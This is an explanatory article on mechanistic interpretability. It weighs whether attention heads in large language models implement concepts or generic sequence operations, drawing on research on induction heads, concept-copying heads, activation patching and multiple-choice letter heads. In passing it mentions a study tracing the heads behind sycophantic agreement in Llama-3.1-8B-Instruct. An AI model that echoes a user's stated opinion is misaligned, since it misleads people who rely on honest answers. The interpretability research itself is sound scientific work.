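# Whether attention heads in large language models implement abstract concepts or generic sequence processing

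## The two readings and what would tell them apart

An attention head is a component of the transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models. At each point in a text, a head collects information from earlier words and adds it to the model's working state at the current word. A large model contains thousands of heads, and each acquires its behaviour as the model is trained to predict the next word, not through explicit programming.

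Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations a trained network performs, have found attention heads that respond to lists, repeated patterns and the options of multiple-choice questions. Such a head may run a procedure that works on any sequence, whatever the items are, or it may respond to a concept the model has learned, such as "fruit" or "opposite of". Which explanation is right affects how we should expect the head to behave on other inputs, such as a list of made-up words or a list in French.

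### How one head works

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a communication channel that each layer reads from and adds to. The vector is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, and their outputs add up. The other main part of a layer, the MLP, handles each position separately, so information moves between positions only through heads.

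To produce its output at the current position, a head multiplies the residual vector there by a learned matrix, which gives a query. It multiplies the residual vector at every position up to and including the current one by a second matrix, which gives the keys. The dot product of the query with a key is a score, and it is large when the two vectors point the same way. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. A position with a large weight is one that the head "attends to". Finally the head computes a value vector from each position, averages the values using the weights, passes the average through an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. In notation close to that of Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, the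 output at position *t* is

$$a_t=\sum_{i\le t} w_{t,i}\,h_i W_{OV},\qquad w_{t,i}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $h_i$ is the residual vector at position *i* as it enters the layer, $q_t=h_tW_Q$ is the query, $k_i=h_iW_K$ is a key, *d* is the length of these two vectors, and $W_{OV}$ is the product of the value and output matrices.

The formula has two parts, which Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect only the attention weights, and $W_{OV}$ affects only what the head writes once those weights are fixed. To show that the two circuits can be studied separately, Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment in which one runs the model once, records all the attention weights, and then runs it again with those weights frozen. In their simplified models, which have no MLPs,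 the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens.

A concept could be involved in where a head attends or in what it writes. A head might attend by position alone and still write something that depends on meaning. Elhage and colleagues found mainly positional heads in one-layer models, including one that attends to the present or the previous token. In somewhat larger models, they often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, which helps the model predict the right pronoun or verb form. Evidence about what a head responds to therefore does not settle what it writes, or vice versa.

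Current models usually represent position with rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that grow with position, so an attention score can depend on the distance between two tokens as well as on their content. That content includes more than the word itself. By the middle layers, the residual vector at "apple" also contains what earlier layers have added, which may include the information that an apple is a fruit and that this word opens a list. A key computed from that vector can carry either piece of information.

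### Three hypotheses about a head

On the **sequence reading**, a head uses only position, order, repetition or matching, whatever the items mean. The standard candidate is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026) describes two idealised operations of this sort, abstracted from small models trained on puzzles. "Index" takes a number at the current position and copies the letter that many places back. "Retrieval" takes a pair of letters and fetches the earlier pair whose first letter matches the current pair's second. Neither operation uses any information about the letters except which ones are the same. The sequence reading therefore predicts that a head will behave the same if all the items are replaced but their arrangement and repetitions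 are kept.

On the **concept reading**, a head responds to a meaning, category or relation that stays the same when wording, format or language changes. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, similarly define abstraction as encoding a relation such as "antonym" while discarding details such as "English, multiple-choice". Before crediting an internal state with a concept, Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask that it respond to the thing under its many descriptions, respond less strongly to neighbouring things, and play a causal role in the model's later behaviour. Their example is a feature, meaning a direction in a model's activations that stands for some property, which researchers at Anthropic found for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to descriptions of the bridge in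 several languages and to pictures of it, and reached its strongest activations only when the bridge was present. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model generated text claiming to be the bridge. Labelling a head "fruit" would require comparable evidence.

A head may also depend on particular tokens or on one prompt format, and so implement neither an abstract concept nor generic sequence processing. This is the **surface reading**. Such a head might respond to "apple" but not "pear", or work only when options appear in brackets after a question. This hypothesis deserves more attention than it gets, because a head tested with only one template can appear to implement an abstract concept or generic sequence processing when it does neither.

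The sequence and concept readings conflict only if each is meant to describe everything a head does. A general operation can take a concept as its input. For example, the rule "attend to whichever item fits the description in the question" works for any list and any description, such as "fruit". Programmers call this a filter function, which takes a collection and a test to apply to each member. Sen Sharma and colleagues report heads of roughly this kind in Llama-70B, a large model from Meta. Such a head applies a generic operation to a concept, so there is no good answer to which of the two it "really" implements.

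### An invented example

Suppose a prompt contains the list "apple, watch, monkey", and at the end of the list an attention head gives the three items scores of 3, 0 and 0. (The example is made up, the scores are already divided by √*d*, and all other tokens are left out.) Since *e*³ is about 20.1 and *e*⁰ is 1, the exponentials add up to about 22.1. Dividing each by this sum gives weights of roughly 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, so the head attends almost entirely to "apple".

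"It attends to the first item" and "it attends to the fruit" both explain these numbers perfectly. Testing more lists that begin with a fruit would not help, because the fruit would still be the first item. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the general point with sentiment and topic: testing whether a model treats them separately requires cases in which one changes and the other stays the same.

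Reordering the list to "watch, monkey, apple" would distinguish the two readings. If the head selects by position, the weight of 0.91 would now be on "watch", but if it selects fruit, the weight would still be on "apple", which is now last.

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, turn this test into a pair of definitions. A head acts *positionally* on an input if the scores stay where they are when the items change places, and *symbolically* if each score moves with its item. They also prove that a head cannot do both unless it attends to everything equally. Put a different item into a slot and note how much the score at that slot changes; call the average squared change, over all items and all orders, Δ_pos. Then move an item to a different slot, note how much the item's own score changes, and call that average Δ_sym.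 The theorem says that

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{scores})\le \Delta_{\text{pos}}+\Delta_{\text{sym}}$$

The scores 3, 0 and 0 have a variance of 2, so the two quantities cannot both be near zero. A pure "first item" head has Δ_pos = 0 and Δ_sym = 4.

A long list has too many possible orders to try them all, so Urrutia and colleagues swap two blocks of text at a time. They compare the pair of attention weights before and after each swap using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Swapping "apple" and "monkey" in the invented list would give a pure "first item" head a positional score of 1 and a symbolic score of about 0.1. They applied the method to Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, on a prompt that listed 256 people with their favourite colours and then asked about one of them. Heads in early layers were mostly positional, while heads in late layers tended to be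 symbolic. Some heads were mixed. The first head of layer 12, for example, scored fairly high on both because it behaved positionally at some of the rotation speeds in its position encoding and symbolically at others.

"Symbolic" here means only that attention follows content. If the attention weight follows "apple" to the end of the list, the head may respond to fruit, to food, to the token "apple", or to a match with the word "apple" elsewhere in the prompt. The retrieval operation on letter pairs is fully symbolic but involves no concept. Reordering the list can rule out "first item", but showing that the head responds to fruit requires further changes, each of which separates fruit from one of the other possibilities. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts, with "first item" representing the sequence reading.

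| Change to the prompt | Sequence reading: "first item" | Concept reading: "fruit" | Surface reading: the token "apple", or this one layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense items: "dax, blick, wug" | Attends to "dax" | No item stands out, unless the prompt gives one of the words a meaning | A head keyed to the token finds nothing; a head keyed to the layout works as before |
| Another language: "montre, singe, pomme" | Attends to "montre" (watch) | Attends to "pomme" (apple) | The token head finds nothing; the layout head works as before |
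| Another layout: one item per line, with "watch" first | Attends to "watch" | Attends to "apple" | The token head still attends to "apple"; the layout head stops working |
| Ordinary text with no list or question | Repeats its operation wherever the text has a comparable order | Responds where fruit comes up, in a recipe for instance | Inactive unless the token or the template happens to occur |

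No single test in the table rules out every alternative. Changing the layout cannot distinguish a head for fruit from a head for the token "apple", but translating the words can, provided that they share no tokens across the two languages ("banana" and "banane" would be a poor choice). A head that depends on a particular layout will still look fully general when tested with nonsense words.

The table also leaves out the compound case, in which a head applies a general selection rule that takes a concept as its input. One can test for this by keeping the list and asking for the animal instead of the fruit. A head specialized for fruit should still attend to "apple", while a head that applies whatever description it receives should attend to "monkey".

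### The experimental tools

An experiment needs both a change to the prompt and a way to measure the head. Researchers have several ways to measure a head, which test different things and can disagree about the same head, as Quirke (2026) found in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*. Published claims sometimes ignore these differences. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their methods support.

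The easiest method is to look at **attention patterns**, the attention weights themselves. They show where a head attends, which is often enough to suggest a hypothesis, but not whether that attention matters to the model's predictions. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount how this became clear around 2019, when one group found that very different attention weights could yield the same predictions and another found that deleting the most heavily weighted tokens often made little difference. The weights also don't show what the head copies, which the OV circuit determines.

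**Ablation** means removing a head's contribution and recording what the model can no longer do. The researcher may set the head's output to zero or replace it with an average over many prompts, which is less likely to put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. If performance falls, the model was relying on the head. If performance does not fall, the model may still have been using the head, because another head may do the same job or later layers may compensate. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the output metric and the reference data among the choices that can alter a result. A drop in performance also does not show what the head computed. In the invented example, both the "first item" and "fruit" readings predict that removing the head will give the model trouble naming the fruit when the fruit comes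 first.

**Activation patching** is more informative, since it replaces an internal state with a specific alternative. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, saves the state of some component, and inserts it while the model processes another prompt. Opiełka and colleagues use pairs like this one. The clean prompt reads "Hot→Cold, Big→Small, Clean→?", and the corrupted prompt reads "House→Cold, Eagle→Small, Clean→?", which destroys the pattern of opposites. They insert a head's average output from clean prompts into the corrupted run, and the head's effect is the resulting change in the probability of the right answer, "Dirty":

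$$\text{effect}=P(\text{Dirty}\mid\text{corrupted prompt, head patched})-P(\text{Dirty}\mid\text{corrupted prompt})$$

Patching from clean to corrupted shows what can restore a behaviour, while patching from corrupted to clean shows what can break it. The guide *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) treats the choice between them as a crucial step. The two directions can give different results, and so can patching and ablation. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in an idealised model, patching any one of several components can be enough to flip an answer even when removing any one of them does not.

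Another method is to patch only one component of a head. Sen Sharma and colleagues transfer just the query, from a prompt where the task is to find an item of one category to a prompt with a different target category. The two prompts' lists share no items. If attention in the second prompt then shifts to the item that fits the first prompt's category, the query cannot have carried the answer itself, because that item never appeared in the first prompt. They also average the query over versions of the first prompt with the correct item in different positions, to remove information about order. This distinguishes "fruit" from "first item" much better than patching the head's whole output, which might contain little more than the word "apple".

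Patching one head at a time can miss effects that arise only when two heads change in a particular combination. Suppose head A feeds head B. Patching A makes B recompute its output, and patching B leaves A at its normal value, so no run changes A while holding B at some other value. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work out how much this could hide in an idealised case, where each connection is a straight-line function and the hypotheses are cubic polynomials. Single patches can detect 7 of the hypotheses' 10 degrees of freedom when there are two components, and 16 of 56 when there are five. The problem may be smaller in practice. When they ran the missing combinations on a well-studied pair of connected heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, changing the upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by a median of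 2.62% of its usual size. However, they tested only one connection in a small model, and they call the result exploratory.

A **linear probe** is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as "the question is about fruit", from a head's output. A successful probe shows that a weighted sum can extract the information, but not that the model does extract it. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), a study of how language models encode time horizons, ranked heads by how well they encoded the horizon and by how much they affected the model's behaviour. The head with the largest effect was almost never among those that encoded it best. A probe can also confuse a concept with a position in the sequence. If the fruit always came first in the training prompts, a probe for "fruit" may have learned to detect "first".

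**Representational similarity analysis** avoids training anything. It asks whether a head's outputs are more alike for prompts that share a property. Opiełka and colleagues wrote 50 prompts for each combination of seven relations (antonym, synonym, singular to plural and so on) and three formats, 1,050 in all. For a given head they computed the cosine similarity of its outputs for every pair of prompts. They then marked each pair 1 if the two prompts shared a relation and 0 if they did not, ignoring format, and took the rank correlation between the similarities and the marks:

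$$\text{score}=\rho\big(\cos(v_i,v_j),\,D_{ij}\big),\qquad D_{ij}=1\text{ if prompts } i \text{ and } j \text{ share a relation, else }0$$

A high score means that the head's outputs group by relation across formats, as the concept reading predicts. Marking pairs by format instead of relation tests the surface reading in the same way. Like a probe, the method is observational, so a head can score high without affecting the model's answer. Opiełka and colleagues also point out that their score favours heads that encode all seven relations, so it could miss a head that encodes only one.

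## Heads that copy: tokens or word meanings

When a name or phrase starts to repeat in a text, a language model tends to complete it the way it appeared before. Induction heads do much of this copying, and they are the standard candidate for heads that implement generic sequence processing. Elhage and colleagues worked out in 2021 how these heads operate in two-layer models without MLPs. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then studied them in 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters.

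The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. Suppose each word is one token, and a story contains "Mrs Dursley" and, some sentences later, "Mrs" again.

1. In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* attends from every position to the one before it and copies what is there. The residual vector at "Dursley" now includes the information that "Mrs" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its query from the second "Mrs". It computes its keys from the information that the previous-token head wrote, so the key at "Dursley" encodes "Mrs". The query and this key match, and the head attends to "Dursley".
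3. The head's OV circuit copies "Dursley" to the current position, which makes it more probable as the next token.

For tokens $x_1,\dots,x_t$, the pair of heads follows the rule

$$\text{find an } i \text{ with } x_{i-1}=x_t,\ \text{then predict } x_i$$

The word "Dursley" affects what the head writes but not where it attends. A one-layer model cannot follow this rule, because the score for "Dursley" would have to depend on the word before it, and no earlier head has copied information about that word to the position of "Dursley". Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture to mix each key with the previous position's key, in a proportion that the model learned. This gives each key the information that a previous-token head would otherwise supply. One-layer models with this change became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, which ordinary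 one-layer models hardly do.

### The test on random tokens

The induction rule should also work on random tokens, and Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by this behavior. They gave a model a repeated sequence of random tokens and scored each head on two properties. *Prefix matching* measures how much the head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. *Copying* measures how much the head raises the probability of the token it attends to. A head that scores well on both cannot be relying on which words usually go together, because the tokens were chosen at random.

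Researchers now use the test as a routine control. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) applies it to ten heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that carry a stated opinion into the model's answer, to check that they are not just copying. Seven of the model's 1,024 heads rank in the top 5% on both scores, and none of the ten is among them. Another component also seems able to take over verbatim copying. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), models with a built-in copying component developed 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and copied random sequences better.

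A head that passes the test may do more than exact matching. In a replication published with Olsson and colleagues' own results, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention scores of heads in two-layer models with idealised rules. An exact "attend to the previous token" rule recovered 99% of the performance that the model lost when he removed the previous-token head. For the induction head, the exact-match rule recovered only about 65%. Letting the rule match two tokens in a row added another 10 percentage points, leaving about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained. Longer matches matter in larger models too. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) found 107 heads in Mistral-7B that respond clearly to a one-token match, and 101 of them respond at least 1.5 times as strongly to a longer match.

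In their 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found heads that pass the random-token test and also do something more abstract. One attends from a sentence in one language to the matching point of the same sentence in another, jumping forward or back where the word order differs. Another works on lines in which two words are followed by a number that depends on the words' categories. At the end of "January bird", it attends mainly to an earlier "April fish", which is also a month followed by an animal, and largely ignores "grey bird", which shares a word. On a range of such problems, about 65% of its attention went to the correct positions.

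Olsson and colleagues call these examples anecdotal, and the translation head only partly fits their definition. Its prefix-matching score is 0.85, but its copying score is only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for a head that copies literally. They suspect that later layers have to finish processing its output. Still, the examples showed that a head can behave like a pure sequence processor on random tokens and respond to meaning on ordinary text, so the random-token test cannot rule out that heads implement concepts.

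### Copying a whole word at once

A head that copies token by token has difficulty with translation, because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) proposed that models also contain *concept induction heads*, which copy a whole word or name at once. They call the familiar kind *token induction heads*, and because these work on any token, they belong to the sequence reading and not the surface reading. The term "dual route" comes from the psychology of reading, where one route turns letters into sounds and the other goes straight to the meaning. One patient who lost the first route after a brain injury read "canary" as "parrot".

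Feucht and colleagues used activation patching to find the two kinds of head in four open models (Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b). In one example, the word is "waxwing", which consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". The clean prompt contains random tokens followed by "waxwing", then a line break, then the same random tokens and "w". The corrupted prompt keeps the text after the line break but replaces everything before it with different random tokens. The researchers take one head's output at the last random token of the clean prompt, just before the final "w", insert it at the same place in the corrupted prompt, and check whether this makes "ax" more probable as the token after "w".

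The experiment measures the probability of "ax", the second token after the patched position. At that position, an ordinary induction head would copy "w", the next token. That would not make "ax" more probable, because the prompt already supplies "w", and the corrupted prompt has no earlier "waxwing" from which another head could copy the rest. If "ax" becomes more probable, the patched output must have carried information about more than the next token. The simplest explanation is that it carried the whole word.

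Write $c_1,c_2,\dots$ for the tokens of a name or word *c*, and $\mathcal C$ for the set of 1,024 names and other multi-token items that Feucht and colleagues used. A head's concept-copying score is the average increase

$$\text{ConceptCopying}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal C|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal C}\Big(P(c_2\mid\text{corrupted, head patched})-P(c_2\mid\text{corrupted})\Big)$$

The token-copying score uses sequences of random tokens $r_1,r_2,\dots$ from a set $\mathcal R$ in place of real words, and measures the very next token:

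$$\text{TokenCopying}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal R|}\sum_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big(P(r_1\mid\text{corrupted, head patched})-P(r_1\mid\text{corrupted})\Big)$$

A head could also raise $c_2$ by copying the next two tokens as a list rather than as a word. To test this, Feucht and colleagues measured the effect on $r_2$, the second of the random tokens. Some heads did raise it, but in every model the largest effect was at most a third of the largest effect for real words. So heads do copy arbitrary lists to some extent, but this cannot account for most of what the strongest heads do.

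The scores are tiny. The top concept head in Llama-2-7b, 14.1 (layer 14, head 1), scores 0.0011, meaning it raises the probability of the right token by about a tenth of a percentage point, and the next head scores about a tenth of that. Small scores are expected because the experimenter changes one head at one position, and the effect has to reach the next position through later layers. But scores this small are more useful for ranking heads than for showing that any one of them matters.

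### Where the two kinds attend

A head that copies whole words should attend to a word's last token, because heads attend only backwards and the model cannot have identified the full word before that token. Llama-2-7b splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When it is about to repeat the word, its top token heads attend to "window", while its top concept heads attend to "ane".

Feucht and colleagues checked this on 2,048 names. They weighted attention by the length of the value vector, so that positions from which a head copies almost nothing count for little. In Llama-2-7b, a head's token-copying score correlates at 0.63 with its attention to the next token, and its concept-copying score correlates at 0.44 with its attention to the last token of the coming word. Both correlations are statistically significant, and the other three models show the same pattern. The squared correlations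 are about 0.40 and 0.19, so where a head attends is only a rough guide to what it copies, particularly for concept heads.

Concept heads cluster in the early-middle layers, while token heads are more scattered and more common in late layers. Across all heads, the two copying scores are negatively correlated in three of the models and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b. Some heads still copy both tokens and concepts. For example, head 11.2 in Llama-2-7b has the third-highest token-copying score and also attends to "ane" in the "windowpane" example. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may copy the next "thing", whether it is a token or a word.

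*France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) tests the induction heads that Feucht and colleagues identified in Llama-2-7b on sentences that repeat a country's name in a list of alternatives. The heads responded most strongly when the repeated phrase matched exactly, as expected of the token route.

### Removing one kind or the other

The strongest evidence for two routes comes from ablation. Feucht and colleagues gave the models a numbered list of ten words followed by a second list that was missing its last item. Depending on the task, the second list contained English translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised versions or exact copies. In the "nonsense" version, both lists contained random tokens. They replaced the outputs of the top-ranked heads of one kind with their averages over ordinary documents, and tested each model on 1,024 prompts per task.

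In Llama-2-7b, removing concept heads reduced accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but left nonsense copying intact. Removing token heads destroyed nonsense copying, but the model could still translate and produce synonyms and antonyms. Together, these results count against the explanation that one set of heads is simply more important, because removing that set should then have hurt every task more. The model could still copy lists of English words after either ablation, as expected if it can copy them by form or by meaning.

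With the top 32 token heads removed, the models began to paraphrase. Given two copies of a sentence that began "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines", Llama-2-7b wrote "I have reread my comments on his lines". Asked to repeat a short Python loop, Llama-3-8b produced a one-line version of the same computation. Of the four models, only Llama-3-8b produced altered code that was still equivalent to the original. On word lists, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b stopped copying altogether. The paraphrases are a handful of chosen examples, and 32 was the number of heads that showed the effect best.

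The separation is also less clean in some models. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads damaged nonsense copying too. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads hurt translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for the Pythia result, but they suggest that the two functions may not have fully separated, since Pythia was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens and the other models on at least 2 trillion. OLMo-2-7b's training history gives this idea some support, because several of its top concept heads scored high on token copying before they became concept heads. Pythia's training history shows no such clear pattern.

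When a word is a single token, the next token is also the end of the word, so a token head attends to the same place as a concept head. When Feucht and colleagues controlled for word length in Llama-2-7b, the split between translation and verbatim copying was weaker for single-token words but still visible. The concept heads therefore do more than handle multi-token words, but some of the contrast in the main experiment comes from how the tokenizer splits words.

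*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) looks for the two routes in a different task. One sentence uses "he" for a technician, the next uses "she" for a customer, and the model must then choose a pronoun for the technician. A concept route should retrieve the technician together with "he", while a token route should repeat the latest pronoun. In OLMo-2-7b, removing the 11 heads that did most to restore the technician's pronoun cut accuracy from 0.80 to 0.16, while removing 11 random heads changed nothing. No similarly small set of heads accounted for the token route. In OLMo-2-1B, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.44 only after 72 heads were removed, and removing 72 random heads lowered it by 0.22. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing a single token-copying head raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90, which suggests that the routes compete. Unlike in OLMo-2-7b,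 removing the 11 concept heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy no more than removing random ones.

These results fit the dual-route picture, but they do not test meaning very directly. "Technician" recurs exactly, and "he" is one token, so a head could find the right pronoun by matching a literal token over a longer distance. Trinley and colleagues separate a person's pronoun from the most recent one.

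### The same word in another language

Changing the language gives a better test of what concept heads carry. Feucht and colleagues took one prompt that asks the model to translate a word from Spanish to Italian and another that asks it to translate a different word from Japanese to Chinese. They recorded the outputs of the top concept heads at the end of the first prompt and inserted them at the end of the second. The model then tended to produce the first prompt's word in Chinese. For example, when the Spanish word meant "child", Llama-2-7b answered with the Chinese word for "child". If the heads carried the written form of the answer, the model should have produced the Italian word. The same intervention worked in Llama-3-8b and with other sets of languages, to varying degrees.

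In one set of languages, patching the heads that carry the task, known as function-vector heads, had the opposite effect, changing the output language but not the word's meaning. So patching the concept heads does not simply import the whole first prompt. The result is also hard to explain on the surface reading, because what the concept heads carried still had its effect in a language that appeared nowhere in the first prompt. However, the effect was strongest when about 80 of Llama-2-7b's 1,024 heads were patched together, so the evidence is about the group, and some of its heads may contribute little or carry something else.

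Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, obtained a related result in Llama-2-7b from the heads' weights, with no copying task at all. They added up the OV matrices of the top 80 concept heads and used the sum to transform the model's internal vectors for single words. Then they did arithmetic on the transformed vectors, of the form

$$\text{Athens}-\text{Greece}+\text{China}\approx\text{Beijing}$$

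and counted an answer as correct if the right word was the nearest candidate. Accuracy was 80%, against 47% for the untransformed vectors. The matrices of the top token heads did better on changes of spelling, such as "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" giving "dancing". Plural nouns worked with either set. Plural verbs worked only with the token heads, perhaps because a verb's plural is a matter of grammatical agreement and adds nothing to its meaning.

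The ablations showed that translation needs the concept heads, and the weights also show that these heads favour meaning over form even when there is nothing to copy. The concept and token sets each did better than the sum of all heads' matrices on most of the tasks suited to them, so the improvement does not come from passing the vectors through just any attention heads.

### A head that matches rhymes

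A head can also use an abstract property to select where it attends while copying literal tokens. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes such a head in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model. In a passage of verse, the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after an earlier "dream". "Gleam" has not occurred before, so there is no exact match for the head to attend to.

Luger and colleagues explained the attention by splitting the residual vectors at the two positions into features. The score then breaks up into a sum of contributions, one for each pair of features. If $f_a$ and $g_b$ are the feature vectors at the current and the earlier position, scaled by how active they are, then

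$$\text{score}\approx\sum_{a,b}(f_aW_Q)\cdot(g_bW_K)$$

plus terms for whatever the features fail to capture. The leading pair consists of a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, on the query side, and one for a line break after an "ee" sound, on the key side. In an ordinary induction head the corresponding pair would be "current token is X" and "token after X". The same analysis of the OV circuit gives "current token is a line break" as the main input and "say a line break" as the main output, exactly as in literal copying. So the head matches by sound, but what it copies is a plain token.

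"Dream" and "gleam" also share their last three letters, so this example alone cannot show whether the head matched sound or spelling. "Dream" and "theme" would be a better pair because they rhyme but have different endings on the page. The analysis also decomposes what the head did on only one passage, without an intervention to confirm that the sound features caused the attention. The pattern does not seem to be limited to verse, though. Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages or kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". In general, the early-layer induction heads copied literally, while those in the middle layers matched more loosely.

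Another Anthropic study, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), does include an intervention. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally". The heads involved attended to the earlier "Sally" partly because a feature for "name of an aunt or uncle" was active there, although simple token induction could have produced the same prediction. When the researchers removed only this feature from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted typical names for aunts. They had to change between 3% and 10% of the model's heads, apparently because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

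When "Aunt Mary Sue" was followed later by "Aunt Mary", two kinds of match contributed separately to the attention score. One paired "Mary" with "token after 'Mary'", and the other paired the aunt-or-uncle feature with itself. Exact and conceptual matching can therefore add up in the same score, and what looks like plain token copying may depend on both.

### A new operation or richer inputs?

These results suggest a looser version of the induction rule. Let φ stand for the property that the QK circuit compares and ψ for the property that the OV circuit copies:

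$$\text{find an } i \text{ with } \phi(\text{what came before } i)\approx\phi(\text{what is here now}),\ \text{then write } \psi(i)$$

In literal induction, φ and ψ are both token identities. Olsson and colleagues guessed in 2022 that the more abstract heads run the same mechanism on more abstract features. The rhyme head fits this description well, since its φ is a sound and its ψ is a token.

The concept heads of Feucht and colleagues are nearly the reverse. The prompts used to identify them repeat a random token exactly, and that token shows where the copied word begins. The item numbers in the translation task can do the same. One French list ends with "10. saumons" and the English list stops at "10.", so a head could find the right word by matching "10" and then copy the meaning "salmon". The experiments are good evidence that ψ can be the meaning of a word, but they don't show whether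 φ has to involve meaning.

Two heads can run the same procedure with different weights, so token and concept heads may share one even though they are mostly different heads and removing them damages different abilities. It is harder to reconcile a shared procedure with the fact that concept heads attend to the *end* of a word. A previous-token head gives each position information only about its immediate neighbour. For the last token of "saumons" to match "10", some earlier component must have carried "10" across the whole word, and Feucht and colleagues did not trace how this happens. In the "Aunt Sally" case, Kamath and colleagues found early heads that attend from a first name to the title before it and mark the name as an aunt's. These heads perform the previous-token step using categories instead of positions, which shows that a more flexible first step is possible.

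Concept induction looks like token induction with richer inputs and outputs, plus a first step that can span a whole word. It is not evidence for heads devoted to single concepts, because the same concept heads carry "child" in one prompt and "salmon" in another, and nothing in these experiments links any of them to a category such as fruit. These heads apply a general copying rule to meanings, so the sequence and concept readings are both partly right about them.

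Matching by meaning also seems to have a shorter range than copying meaning. Oskin tested whether models could retrieve a passage from a question that described it without sharing any of its words. They succeeded about 95% of the time when the passage was near the question, but between 0 and 16% of the time in contexts of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, even in a model with 70 billion parameters. At those lengths, models could still retrieve passages that shared a distinctive word with the question. The experiment tested whole models, not single heads, but it suggests that over long distances the first half of the induction rule still depends largely on a repeated word.

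## Heads that track an item's place in a list

An induction head finds its target by matching repeated text, but many questions about lists contain no repetition to match. For example, a model that has selected the third answer to a multiple-choice question still has to produce the letter "C", which has nothing in common with the answer. The model could find the letter by its position in the list. Heads that work this way are the strongest candidates for generic sequence processing, because an item's position doesn't depend on its meaning.

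### Option letters in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, looked for such heads in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. Producing the right letter turned out to be a separate skill from knowing the answer. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter version did so 26% of the time, close to guessing, but reached 32% when Lieberum and colleagues scored it on the text of the answers instead.

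On six topics that Chinchilla handles well, 45 components accounted for 80% of the direct effect favouring the right letter, and 32 of them were attention heads. Some of these heads mostly attend to one fixed letter, and others attend to all four about equally. The *correct letter heads* attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right option and copy it.

Each label comes before its answer, so the residual vector at "C" cannot contain the text of option C. Other heads, mostly earlier in the model, attend to the text of the right answer and carry information about it to the end of the prompt, where the correct letter heads use it in their queries. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that this information takes the form "Nth item in a list", and that each label's key holds a matching number.

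To test the guess, they collected queries and keys from 1,024 prompts, subtracted the averages, and looked for the directions along which the vectors varied most. Three directions captured 65–80% of the variance, and the heads worked as well as before when restricted to them. The keys for the four letters formed clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries pointed towards the cluster for the right answer.

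Finding three dimensions does not show whether a code represents the letters A to D or the positions "first" to "fourth", because any four points fit in three dimensions. In ordinary questions, the letter and position also always match, since B is always second.

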